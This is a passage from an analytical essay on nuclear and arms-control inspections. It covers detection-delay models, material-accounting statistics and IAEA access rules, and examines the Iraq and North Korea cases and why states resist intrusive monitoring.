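where T is the length of the year. Eleven visits that each miss one violation in ten give 33.5 days. The inspectors achieve this by coming at equal intervals, with a slightly longer gap before the final stocktaking, and they can publish the dates. Practitioners sometimes argue for randomising anyway, to keep the operator guessing, but Avenhaus and Krieger show that it gains nothing here. The operator has the same expected delay whenever he starts, and moving the visits about at random leaves the average as it was.

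Surprise helps if the operator cannot see the inspections, as may be true of remote instruments. With one inspection a year that never misses, the average delay before detection falls from T/2, or 183 days, to T/e, or 134 days. The operator then starts cheating on the first day with a probability of 37 per cent. After day 231 the operator does not start cheating and the inspector does not inspect, because the stocktaking is too close.

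The recommendation to publish inspection dates depends entirely on the assumption that every undetected day is worth the same to the violator. That is reasonable for a state that slowly builds up a stock, but it fits a breakout poorly, because twenty days of work may be worth nothing until the last component is finished. For a short breakout window, Dresher's assumption of a deadline is better, and inspectors should keep the dates secret.

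Avenhaus and Krieger also use their model to compare frequent visits with thorough ones. In one example, inspectors check samples from 100 items, and a violator must falsify three of them to obtain a significant quantity. The inspectors want an average delay of 2.9 months. They can visit four times a year and check 40 items each time (160 in all), or visit seven times and check 18 each time (126 in all). Four visits are cheapest if the overhead of a visit exceeds the cost of checking 20 items, and seven are cheapest if the overhead is below the cost of checking six.

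### Why full access can miss a bomb's worth of plutonium

All this assumes that inspectors who arrive in time can recognise a violation. At a plant that handles plutonium in bulk, they may not be able to, even if they can enter every room and take any sample they like. They depend on the stocktaking, and the gap it leaves between the books and the measured stock is the *material unaccounted for*:

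opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If no material had been diverted from a plant and every measurement were perfect, the amount of material unaccounted for would be zero. Because measurements vary, the figure is sometimes positive and sometimes negative even without diversion, so inspectors have to decide how large a loss should raise an alarm. With the same instruments, lowering that threshold to catch more diversions also produces more false alarms.

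At a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a standard error of 1 per cent in the annual balance would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Cochran gives 1 per cent as the upper end of the range for discrepancies at such plants. If the errors are normally distributed and inspectors accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, they must set the alarm threshold at 132 kg. A state that diverts 8 kg then has about a 6 per cent chance of triggering the alarm, compared with 5 per cent for a state that diverts nothing. The chance of detection reaches 95 per cent only when the state diverts 263 kg, enough for 33 weapons by the IAEA's count. Detecting 8 kg with the same confidence would require measurements about 33 times more precise. Cochran adds that an informer could still reveal the diversion.

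Closing the books more often makes a loss easier to detect, but it also creates more chances for a false alarm. Suppose inspectors close them every month, with an error of 1 per cent of that month's plutonium, or 6.7 kg, and the errors in different months are unrelated. If a state takes 8 kg in one month, a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate has a 33 per cent chance of detecting the loss. But over twelve monthly tests, a plant from which nothing was taken has a 46 per cent chance of failing at least once. If the inspectors tighten the test to bring that chance down to 5 per cent, the chance of detecting the diversion falls to 8 per cent.

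Even these figures are optimistic. An accurate stocktaking usually means stopping the plant and flushing out its tanks and pipes, which no operator wants to do every month. And if the errors come from a badly calibrated instrument, they will add up from month to month instead of partly cancelling.

### Trading false alarms against delay

A *sequential test* makes better use of monthly figures because it combines evidence from successive months. In a common form, inspectors keep a running total. Each month they add the material unaccounted for, subtract a small allowance for error, and reset the total to zero if it goes negative. They raise an alarm when the total passes a limit. The table gives approximate results for the monthly figures above if a state diverts 8 kg every month and inspectors use an allowance of 4 kg.

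| Average time between false alarms | Average delay, each month judged alone | Average delay, running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3.4 months | 2.9 months |
| 20 years | 13 months | 5.8 months |

The running total helps most when an inspectorate wants few false alarms. Keeping false alarms rare still delays detection, and a state would have taken about 46 kg by the average date of the alarm. The running total does little to detect a single theft of 8 kg, because one month's loss seldom pushes it past the limit.

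*Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) shows that an inspector can choose a test using only two averages, the time to a false alarm and the time to a true one, provided that the game has no fixed end and both sides give less weight to later payoffs.

False alarms also affect deterrence. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, had already modelled inspections with both kinds of error, but as a contest in which one side's loss is the other's gain. Avenhaus and Krieger think this unrealistic, because a false alarm costs both sides. In Avenhaus and Canty's version, false alarms make honesty slightly less attractive, since an operator who is already cheating cannot suffer one. With one interim visit a year, the operator stays honest if the penalty is worth more to him than an undetected violation lasting

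(T + αF) / (2 − β),

where α is the chance of a false alarm and F is its cost to him, expressed as the length of undetected violation that would make up for it. Let F be two months. A sensitive test, with α at 20 per cent and β at 10, deters him if the penalty outweighs 6.5 months of violation. A cautious one, with α at 1 per cent and β at 50, needs a penalty that outweighs 8 months. On these numbers, missed violations weaken deterrence far more than false alarms do.

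The model leaves out how false alarms affect the inspectors' credibility. It also assumes that inspectors can resolve every false alarm with certainty and that an inspection takes no time. In practice, someone has to remeasure tanks and question the operator, and the detection delay continues until others believe the result.

They have some reason to be sceptical. Suppose that one plant in a hundred is diverting plutonium in a given year, and inspectors have a very good test that detects 95 per cent of diversions and wrongly flags 5 per cent of compliant plants. When the test raises an alarm, the chance that the plant is really diverting is only 16 per cent, because compliant plants are so much more common. With the annual balance in the example above, the chance would be about 1 per cent, almost the same as before the alarm.

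Whether 16 per cent is enough depends on what the alarm sets off. If a response to a real violation would prevent a loss L, and the same response to an innocent state would cost C, it is worth responding once

(chance of a violation) × L > (chance of innocence) × C.

At 16 per cent, L must be a little over five times C. A second inspection easily meets that condition because it costs little and hardly harms an innocent state, but sanctions may not meet it. An inspectorate can therefore set a low threshold for inspecting again and a much higher one for reporting a violation, though each further inspection uses up part of the breakout window.

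The IAEA's members have never fully agreed on whether to put effort into faster detection or more sensitive detection. *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989), by an IAEA official and a consultant, reported a wide range of views on this choice and on how much timeliness safeguards need. By then, many governments had come to care more about assurance that nobody was diverting material than about deterrence through early detection. A government that mainly wants assurance can wait for a precise annual material balance.

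### Sensors and surprise visits

Continuous sensors avoid part of the measurement problem. A radiation monitor at the exit of a plutonium store only has to register a container that should not be passing, rather than find a small difference between two large totals. A camera can show that somebody opened a vault on a day when the operator reported no work. The signal may reach the inspectorate within hours, but only if the violator uses a route that the sensors cover.

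Remote sensors also produce many false alarms. In 2013, 278 devices reported remotely to the IAEA. If analysts checked each device's record once a day and raised a false alarm in one check out of a thousand, they would have about 100 false alarms a year to resolve. Each failed lamp or power cut leaves a gap in the record, and inspectors must either accept the operator's explanation or go and look. So sensors reduce routine travel, but the inspectorate still needs people who can reach the plant quickly.

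Short-notice random inspections have been part of safeguards at centrifuge plants since the 1980s. According to Miller, as Cochran quotes him, six governments with an interest in the technology, including Germany, Japan and the United States, agreed to let inspectors enter the centrifuge halls. The procedures included an element of surprise, to deter operators from making highly enriched uranium between routine visits, but also had to protect the design of the machines.

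Surprise inspections are hard to organise. Inspectors must be available at short notice, with their equipment and travel papers ready, and visits that could come at any time disrupt both their other work and the plant's. Avenhaus and Krieger concede that a schedule allowing inspections at any moment of the year may be unworkable, because a plant might not admit anyone on a "Sunday at 2:17 a.m."

Advance notice lowers the chance of detection. If inspectors must announce a visit N days ahead, only visits announced in the first W − N days of the window can arrive before it closes. For a seven-day window and the schedule at the start of this section, two days' notice lowers the chance of detection from 19 to 14 per cent, and a week's notice lowers it to zero. If the operator can use the two days to put the material back or move it elsewhere, p also falls, which lowers the chance further.

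## How much access can nuclear inspectors demand, and how quickly?

Inspectors' agreement with a state usually determines in advance how much notice they must give. Nearly every member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons has a *comprehensive safeguards agreement*, based on a model from the early 1970s. Most of these states have also accepted the additional protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access at shorter notice. The IAEA sought the protocol after the older agreement proved inadequate in Iraq and North Korea.

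### What the basic agreement allows

Most visits are *routine inspections*. Under the IAEA's model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), inspectors may compare a plant's records with the state's reports, measure the nuclear material, and check seals and cameras. They may go only to agreed *strategic points*, where they can best measure or watch the material. A routine inspection can show that declared material is missing, but not that someone is enriching uranium in a nearby building. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 inspections and other field activities at over 1,300 sites, an average of two to three per site.

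Inspectors must give at least 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and at sealed stores of those materials. Everywhere else they must give a week's notice. Reactors fall under the one-week rule even if they run on weapon-grade fuel. The IAEA may make some routine inspections without notice, but where practicable it must tell the state roughly when to expect them.

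A state can also delay inspections before the notice period begins. It has 30 days to accept or reject each inspector the IAEA proposes, and the agreement sets no firm deadline for issuing visas. The IAEA therefore needs a pool of inspectors the state has already approved.

*Ad hoc inspections* come first under a new safeguards agreement, before the two sides have agreed on strategic points. The state submits an initial report of all its nuclear material, and inspectors may go wherever that report, or their own checks on it, indicate nuclear material is present. They must give a week's notice, or 24 hours to check a shipment into or out of the country. These visits can expose material that a state made before inspections began and left out of its report.

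Under the basic agreement, inspectors can enter a place that the state has not declared only through a *special inspection*. The IAEA may request one if the state's information and explanations are not adequate for it to do its job. The two sides must consult at once, but inspectors need the state's consent to enter, and the agreement sets no deadline for access.

If a state refuses, the dispute can go to the Board of Governors, the IAEA's executive body of 35 states, and then to arbitration. Two 30-day periods may pass before the arbitration tribunal is complete. The Board can avoid this delay by deciding that access is "essential and urgent" and calling on the state to grant it immediately. If the state still refuses, the Board can find that the IAEA cannot verify that no diversion has taken place, and report this to the UN Security Council. The Board must first give the state "every reasonable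 opportunity" to offer reassurance, and it has no deadline for any of these steps. Inspectors cannot force their way in, and the Board itself can do little more to penalize the state than withdraw technical assistance and suspend its membership rights.

Some states with little declared material have an additional exemption. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 13 states still had an old form of *small quantities protocol*, which suspends the IAEA's right to verify anything in those states. The IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about them.

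### Iraq and the buildings next door

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted safeguards in 1972. In the 1980s, inspectors went about twice a year to Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, to check the fuel of its research reactors, and the fuel was always there. But from about 1982, Iraqi scientists were working on material for a bomb, partly at other sites and partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. These buildings contained no strategic points, so inspectors on a routine visit had no right to enter them.

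The Iraqis relied mainly on *calutrons*, which accelerate charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. Uranium-235 is lighter than uranium-238 and follows a tighter curve, so the two isotopes land in different collectors. The United States had used calutrons to enrich the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb but later abandoned them as inefficient, and few foreign analysts thought to look for them in Iraq. The Iraqis also worked on centrifuges and weapon design.

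The IAEA could have asked for a special inspection in Iraq. *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation*, a textbook on safeguards, notes that a conference of the treaty's members encouraged the agency to use this right in 1990 (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019). But inspectors have to say where they want to go, and they did not know of any suspicious site in Iraq. The IAEA had no settled practice of using satellite images or member states' intelligence.

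Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and soon began a crash plan to build a bomb from the reactor fuel that inspectors were checking. France and the Soviet Union had supplied the fuel, which was enriched to up to 93 per cent and contained enough uranium for roughly one weapon. Iraq planned to extract the uranium, enrich some of it further, and have a weapon by April 1991. Inspectors visited in November 1990 and found all the fuel in place. They had enough access to notice any missing fuel, but at their usual interval they would not have returned until about May 1991, a month after the planned completion date.

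Iraq would probably have missed its deadline, because it had neither a finished weapon design nor the small centrifuge cascade that the plan required. The American-led bombing that began on 17 January 1991 ended the attempt before Iraq had extracted the uranium. The IAEA accounted for the fuel after the war but learned of the plan only in August 1995, when Iraq disclosed it after Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the weapons programmes, defected.

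The larger, hidden programme came to light sooner, because the ceasefire terms gave inspectors much wider powers than a safeguards agreement does. In June 1991 a defector described the calutrons, and American satellites photographed crews moving large equipment. On 28 June inspectors caught up with a convoy removing calutron parts and photographed it while Iraqi guards fired into the air. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme on 7 July. On 18 July the Board found Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement, a violation that had gone undetected for about nine years, and reported it to the Security Council. The Council condemned the breach 28 days later, on 15 August.

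### A plutonium discrepancy in North Korea

North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985. It should have had a safeguards agreement in force within 18 months, but took more than six years. Meanwhile, it operated a reactor at Yongbyon and built a plant there to separate plutonium from the reactor's fuel. In its initial report, on 4 May 1992, it declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated in a single experiment in 1990.

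Ad hoc inspections began within weeks. The inspectors collected plutonium, waste and dust from the plant, and laboratories worked out when the plutonium had been separated. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.3 years. Separation removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate. If R is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, then

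years since separation = 20.6 × ln(1 + R).

This calculation leaves out the decay of the americium itself, which is very slow. For a sample measured in mid-1992, a ratio of 0.05 points to separation in 1991, 0.10 to 1990 and 0.16 to 1989. The IAEA concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium in all three years. The waste also did not match the plutonium it had supposedly come from. The inspectors could not tell whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

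Inspectors could have learned more at two sites in Yongbyon that appeared to hold waste from the undeclared work. American satellite images showed that one had been deliberately hidden under earth. North Korea said both were military sites with no connection to its nuclear programme. On 9 February 1993, nine months after the initial report, the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of the two sites, and North Korea refused.

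The Board gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, which requires three months' notice. On 1 April, 51 days after Blix's request, the Board found North Korea in breach and referred the case to the Security Council. On 11 May the Council called on it to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, on the 89th day of the notice period.

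During these negotiations the inspectors lost another source of evidence. In May 1994 North Korea began to unload about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor. Inspectors could have measured selected rods from known positions in the core to determine whether this was the reactor's first load of fuel or the operators had secretly removed an earlier one. But the operators mixed up the rods, and in June the IAEA reported that it could no longer carry out this test.

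The United States considered sanctions and an air strike on Yongbyon before reaching the Agreed Framework with North Korea on 21 October 1994. North Korea froze the reactor and the separation plant, and IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze. In return, North Korea was to receive fuel oil and two power reactors. It did not have to admit inspectors to the disputed sites until much of the work on the new reactors was complete, and the inspection never took place.

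There was a case for this bargain. American intelligence thought North Korea might already have separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs, but the unloaded rods held another 25 to 30 kg, more than three significant quantities. The Americans settled for keeping the rods under seal and left the question of the earlier plutonium unanswered.

### What the additional protocol added

A request for a special inspection looks like an accusation, and in the three decades after 1993 the IAEA did not formally demand another. It wanted ways to look routinely for undeclared work. It already had legal authority for some of these measures but needed new authority for others, so in May 1997 the Board approved the model additional protocol.

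The protocol, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), requires a state to describe every building on its nuclear sites. The state must also declare its uranium mines, the manufacture of certain equipment, and any research on enrichment or reprocessing, even if the research uses no nuclear material. It must update most of this information once a year, and inspectors can compare the declarations with what they see.

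To use *complementary access*, the IAEA must normally give 24 hours' written notice and state its reasons. If inspectors are already at a site for another inspection, they can ask to enter any other building there at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. At Tuwaitha, this would have got them into the buildings next door the same day.

Inspectors can use complementary access at nuclear sites and mines without grounds for suspicion, but they are not allowed to work through a state's whole declaration "mechanistically or systematically". At other declared places, such as a factory that makes centrifuge parts, they need a question or an inconsistency to resolve. The state normally gets a chance to explain before the IAEA asks for access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

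The IAEA can also name any other location in the country, including a military base, but its inspectors must start by taking environmental samples there. They may look around and use radiation detectors only if the samples do not resolve the question. A state that is "unable" to let them in must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA at a neighbouring location or by other means. The protocol does not specify who decides whether a state is unable, so a state that doesn't want to admit inspectors has an incentive to claim that it is.

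| Visit | Where inspectors may go | Minimum notice | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Agreed strategic points | 24 hours or a week; some visits unannounced | Missing declared material |
| Ad hoc | Wherever the initial report or checks on it indicate nuclear material | A week; 24 hours for shipments | Errors in the initial report |
| Special | Any relevant place, if the state agrees | No fixed period | Undeclared material or work |
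| Complementary, during another inspection | Anywhere on the same site | Two hours, or less in exceptional cases | Undeclared work beside declared work |
| Complementary, all other cases | Declared places; other locations for sampling first | 24 hours | Undeclared work, or traces of it |

*Environmental sampling* usually means wiping a surface with a clean cotton cloth. Particles of nuclear material invariably escape from the places where people process it, according to Rosenthal and colleagues, and laboratories can analyse them one at a time. The ratio of uranium isotopes in a particle shows how far the uranium has been enriched and sometimes how it was enriched. The IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared places in Iran through complementary access visits that began in 2019.

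Twenty-four hours' notice is less of a problem for sampling than for a visual search. A state can drive a centrifuge away overnight, but it will struggle to remove every particle the machine left behind. However, an inspector recognises a centrifuge at once, whereas samples must go to a laboratory and often take weeks or months to analyse. The IAEA has to report its results to the state within 30 days of establishing them, but the protocol sets no deadline for the analysis. If the results leave questions open, inspectors have to go back. At a location the IAEA has just heard about, the 24 hours' notice may therefore be a small part of the detection delay.

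To find an unknown site, the IAEA might collect air, water or soil samples over a wide area. The protocol also provides for this, but the IAEA may not ask for it until the Board has approved the method and its procedures.

A state can request *managed access* to protect commercial secrets, information that would help others build weapons, or the safety and security of a site. The state might cover equipment, switch off screens or keep inspectors to an agreed route. The arrangements must still allow the IAEA to establish credibly that no undeclared activity is taking place there. But the state and the IAEA may disagree about what that requires, and the protocol, unlike the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, sets no deadline for resolving the dispute.

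The protocol also requires states to allow *remote monitoring* by cameras and instruments. This monitoring needs no notice and can reveal an unreported movement of material or a sudden loss of signal. A state might try to deceive a camera by placing a picture of the normal scene in front of the lens. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest using two cameras with different focal lengths, because one picture will not look right through both lenses. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA approved routine remote transmission from reactors in the United Arab Emirates.

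If a state refuses access under the protocol, the matter goes through the same route to the Board and the Security Council, again with no deadlines. In June 2025, 144 states had a protocol in force and 47 states with safeguards agreements did not. By June 2026, the IAEA had drawn the "broader conclusion" for 75 states, meaning that all their nuclear material remains in peaceful use, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). It was still working towards that conclusion for 63 others with both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol.

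The IAEA now uses complementary access mainly to cover the secret steps in the acquisition paths that it maps for each state. It sorts these paths by whether they would take up to two years, two to five years, or longer, and concentrates on the short ones and those that involve sensitive material. This helps it choose where to look, but in an open breakout inspectors would already know that.

### From the expulsion of inspectors to a nuclear test

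The Agreed Framework kept the fuel rods at Yongbyon under seal for eight years. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, which inspectors at Yongbyon could not see. The United States and its partners stopped the oil deliveries, and on 12 December North Korea announced that it would restart its reactor. On 22 December it began cutting the IAEA's seals and disabling the cameras. It ordered the inspectors out on 27 December, and they left on 31 December.

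This time the violation was obvious at once. The operators turned the camera to the wall, and although a camera cannot stop anyone from moving fuel, the IAEA knew that they had something to hide.

On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty. The required three months' notice should have given other governments some time to react. But Rosenthal and colleagues explain that North Korea counted the 89 days that had run before it suspended an earlier withdrawal, and claimed that its new withdrawal would take effect the next day. Other governments have disputed ever since whether this was valid.

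On 12 February the Board referred the matter to the Security Council, 43 days after the inspectors had left. The Council discussed it in April and took no action. North Korea later said it had finished reprocessing the 8,000 rods by the end of June. If so, the Council had about four and a half months after the referral to act before the plutonium was ready for use in weapons. North Korea held its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions five days later.

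In the table, the time to referral runs from the start of each violation. For the disputed plutonium, the violation starts with the false report of May 1992, because North Korea had separated the material before its safeguards agreement took effect.

| | Iraq's hidden programme | North Korea's undeclared plutonium | North Korea's breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation begins | about 1982 | 4 May 1992 | 22 December 2002 |
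| First clear signal | June 1991 | second half of 1992 | 22 December 2002 |
| Board's finding and referral | 18 July 1991 | 1 April 1993 | 12 February 2003 |
| Council's first formal action | 15 August 1991, condemnation | 11 May 1993, call to comply | 14 October 2006, sanctions |
| Time from violation to referral | about 9 years | 11 months | 52 days |
| Time from referral to Council action | 28 days | 40 days | 44 months |

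In Iraq, the inspectors missed the violation. Better information and the right to enter a neighbouring building might have exposed it years earlier. The Council's quick reaction in 1991 is less instructive, because Iraq had just lost a war and was already under sanctions.

The North Korean case was mainly a failure to respond. In 1993 the inspectors had evidence that North Korea's report was false within a year of receiving it, and in 2003 the Board knew about the breakout from the first day. More access would not have revealed the breakout noticeably sooner. Responding was difficult because China and Russia opposed sanctions, the United States was preparing to invade Iraq, and North Korean artillery could hit Seoul. Iklé had warned in 1961 that a violator might be able to discourage a reaction, and North Korea could do so before it had tested a nuclear weapon.

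Both detection and response fell short in North Korea. Inspectors did not see the enrichment work and never learned how much plutonium the country had separated before 1992. A special inspection in 1993 might have answered the plutonium question, and governments that distrusted American satellite images might have found its results more persuasive. It is doubtful that this would have changed any votes on sanctions, since the Council did so little in 2003, when nobody disputed the facts.

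In 2009 the Security Council promised to address any future notice of withdrawal from the treaty "without delay", but it set no deadline and no automatic penalty. IAEA inspectors returned to Yongbyon in 2007 under a new agreement, and North Korea expelled them again in 2009. In *Safeguards in 2025*, the IAEA still listed being ready to return to North Korea "if and when requested" as one of its aims.

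## Why do states withhold access that would bring evidence sooner?

North Korea probably refused a special inspection in 1993 because it had plutonium to hide. But a state that is keeping an agreement may also turn inspectors away, because what they see could help an enemy attack it. Inspectors who check a base for banned missiles also learn where the guards stand and how good the air defences are.

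In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals seldom agree to limit their arms, even when a deal would save both of them money, mainly because of a *transparency–security trade-off*. Monitoring has to reveal enough to assure one side that the other is not cheating. But if it reveals too much, the watching side may prefer to attack, or to build up its own forces, rather than keep the deal.

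### How much openness does a deal need?

In their model, one state decides in each period whether to try to arm. Its rival can reward it for holding back or take costly action, such as sanctions, an arms build-up or war. An attempt to arm succeeds within the period with probability λ, and the rival then sees the new weapons. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, monitoring exposes it with probability τ. Either way, the cheat loses its reward, which can be no larger than S, the amount the two sides save between them by avoiding conflict. Leaving out a small discount for later payoffs, a large enough reward can keep the state honest if

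[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k,

where G is what the new weapons would gain it, compared with being punished, and k is the cost of the attempt. Suppose that S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds in one period | Chance of detection needed in that period |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 20% | 63% |

If a state can arm four times as fast, monitoring must be about twelve times as likely to catch it. Suppose that any monitoring with more than a 40 per cent chance of detection would also reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile for the rival. A deal is then possible in the first two rows but not in the third. So the faster a state could break out, the more access its rival needs, and the more likely the state is to think that access too dangerous to grant.

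Coe and Vaynman draw three predictions from the model. If a rival can see enough with its own satellites and spies, the two sides will make a deal without inspections. If it cannot, they will agree on inspections that reveal little beyond compliance. If adequate inspections would reveal too much beyond compliance, there will be no deal.

They also conclude that speed alone never rules out a deal. If monitoring revealed only cheating, the inspected state could safely allow as much monitoring as its rival wanted. The rival would learn of a breakout at once and respond no more slowly than it would have without an agreement, and both sides would have saved money in the meantime. The response might still come too late to stop the breakout, but the rival would be no worse off for having signed. Even that may be too optimistic, because a country that closes its missile factories after signing will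 take longer to respond.

### Battleships, bombers and missiles

Between the world wars, the Washington and London naval treaties limited the great powers' large warships but did not provide for inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in open yards, and governments could follow the work through spies and newspapers. The British Admiralty thought there could be "no real doubt as to the facts".

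The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. Conscripts could fill out an army quickly, and factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. Inspectors might have kept track of this, as Allied inspectors had in Germany after 1918, and France insisted on inspections. But Britain had let its stocks of war material run down and did not want anyone to know. If inspectors exposed what a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard", France might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The Americans worried that Japan would learn too much about their defences in the Philippines.

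*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) reports that Germany repeatedly evaded the limits in the Treaty of Versailles and that by 1927 Britain and France were tired of enforcing them. The inspections in Germany showed that an army could be monitored, at least in a defeated country, but they did not secure lasting compliance.

A 1951 CIA report noted that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but expose more American secrets. Coe and Vaynman argue that a proposed missile freeze failed in 1964, and the similar SALT I talks succeeded a few years later, because spy satellites had improved in between.

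Satellites could not track the smaller, mobile missiles that the 1987 INF Treaty abolished. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of missile facilities at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. Negotiators settled for more limited inspections, including a sensor at a missile plant that could identify banned missiles leaving the plant but did not reveal the design of permitted ones. Both sides knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

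Soviet leaders had also changed their minds, coming to believe that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. This complicates the theory, because the same inspections can seem dangerous to one set of leaders and merely embarrassing to the next. Coe and Vaynman rely on what officials wrote at the time, which partly keeps them from assuming that the trade-off must have been severe whenever negotiations failed. However, they had far fewer internal documents from the Soviet side.

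### Three inspections or seven?

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors, and those visits would also give them opportunities to spy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind for which they needed inspectors.

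Suppose that 50 ambiguous tremors occur in a year and inspectors choose among them at random. With three inspections, they would have a 6 per cent chance of visiting the site of a single secret test, and with seven, a 14 per cent chance. If the state held five tests, the chance of visiting at least one site would be 28 per cent with three inspections and 55 per cent with seven. A government that thought a 30 per cent risk would deter cheating could almost have accepted the Soviet figure of three, while one that insisted on 90 per cent should have rejected both figures. Inspectors would do better if they could pick out the most suspicious tremors.

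Daley regards both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and neither came from seismology. American opponents of a ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Supporters replied that this was difficult to do and risky if discovered. Extra inspections would have been little help against a successfully muffled test, because inspectors need a tremor to know where to go.

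### Iraq, 1991–2003

UN inspectors in Iraq had a legal right to almost unlimited access. They were entitled to go anywhere without notice, take any document and interview anyone. Resolution 687, which the Security Council passed in April 1991 after the Gulf War, required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 km, and all work on nuclear weapons. The IAEA handled the nuclear inspections, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. Iraq had to prove that it had disarmed, as the Arms Control Association explains, and the Council linked the lifting of economic sanctions to that proof. But no foreign troops stayed in Iraq to enforce the inspectors' rights.

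According to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), Saddam Hussein expected inspectors to visit a few times and then clear Iraq. Iraq's first declaration falsely denied that it had any biological weapons or a nuclear weapons programme. Arms Control Today's *Senate Intel Panel Releases Two Iraq Reports* describes how the inspections proved more thorough than Iraq expected, and how it secretly destroyed large amounts of undeclared weapons and related materials. Because no inspector was present, Iraq could not later prove how much it had destroyed.

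Iraq risked little by obstructing the inspectors. Guards could hold them up for an hour or two while staff cleaned out a site, and the likely penalty was continued sanctions or limited air strikes. Iraq also refused until November 1993 to accept long-term monitoring, because it equated the presence of inspectors with continued sanctions, according to the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion.

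By mid-1995 Iraq was pressing UNSCOM to declare the work finished. In August Hussein Kamel defected, and Iraq, fearing what he would reveal, admitted that it had made biological weapons. UNSCOM then searched much harder and increasingly investigated Iraq's concealment methods. This brought it into conflict with the Special Security Organization, which hid weapons programmes and also protected Saddam. The inspectors also wanted to enter his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work.

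The United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him, and some of its intelligence came through the inspections. Time reported that Scott Ritter, a leading inspector, obtained scanners from Israel, and that inspectors carried them in backpacks to tap the communications of Iraqi security units. American officials later confirmed that they had installed listening equipment in Iraq at UNSCOM's request. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the officials gave UNSCOM the intercepts about weapons and kept the rest. They argued that Iraq was to blame, because it used the same institutions to guard both its illicit weapons and its regime.

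American technicians also reportedly hid antennas in equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, and used them to eavesdrop on the Iraqi army. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* cites a Washington Post report that UNSCOM did not know about this operation. The White House would not comment. UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, had already insisted that his organisation did not facilitate spying (RFE/RL (1999)).

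There is less evidence that inspectors took part in plots against Saddam. Ritter claimed that up to nine CIA officials worked with UNSCOM around the time of a failed coup in June 1996, but Inter Press Service noted that his book showed no clear link between their work and the coup.

In October 1997 Iraq accused the American inspectors of spying and expelled most of them. Inspections resumed in early 1998, but Iraq stopped them again in August and shut down monitoring in October, before backing down in November. On 15 December the IAEA reported that it had received the cooperation it needed, while UNSCOM reported new restrictions and no progress. The next day the United States and Britain began 70 hours of air strikes. The press reported that information gathered through UNSCOM had helped Washington choose its targets. If so, the inspections had exposed the regime to the danger that Coe and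 Vaynman describe.

Iraq had no inspectors for almost four years after the strikes. UNSCOM had overseen the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and accounted for nearly all of Iraq's Scud missiles. But it could not confirm how many biological weapons Iraq had made or whether any remained.

Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002, when it faced an American invasion. In January 2003 their new head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that he still had major questions about nerve gas and anthrax. The IAEA reported in February that it had found no evidence of current nuclear weapons work. The inspectors left on 18 March, and the invasion began two days later. The Iraq Survey Group later found that Iraq had destroyed nearly all of its banned weapons years earlier, although Saddam had hoped to revive some of his programmes once sanctions ended.

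### Why did Iraq obstruct the inspectors?

American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it had weapons to hide. Suppose they started by giving a 50 per cent chance that Iraq was armed, and assumed that an armed Iraq would certainly obstruct inspectors while a disarmed one would do so only 10 per cent of the time. Seeing obstruction should then have made them 91 per cent sure that Iraq was armed. But if a disarmed Iraq would also have obstructed inspectors 80 per cent of the time, because Saddam feared a coup, they should have been only 56 per cent sure. A 2006 CIA review, which the National Security Archive (2012) obtained, faulted analysts for not looking at Iraq's behaviour "through an Iraqi prism".

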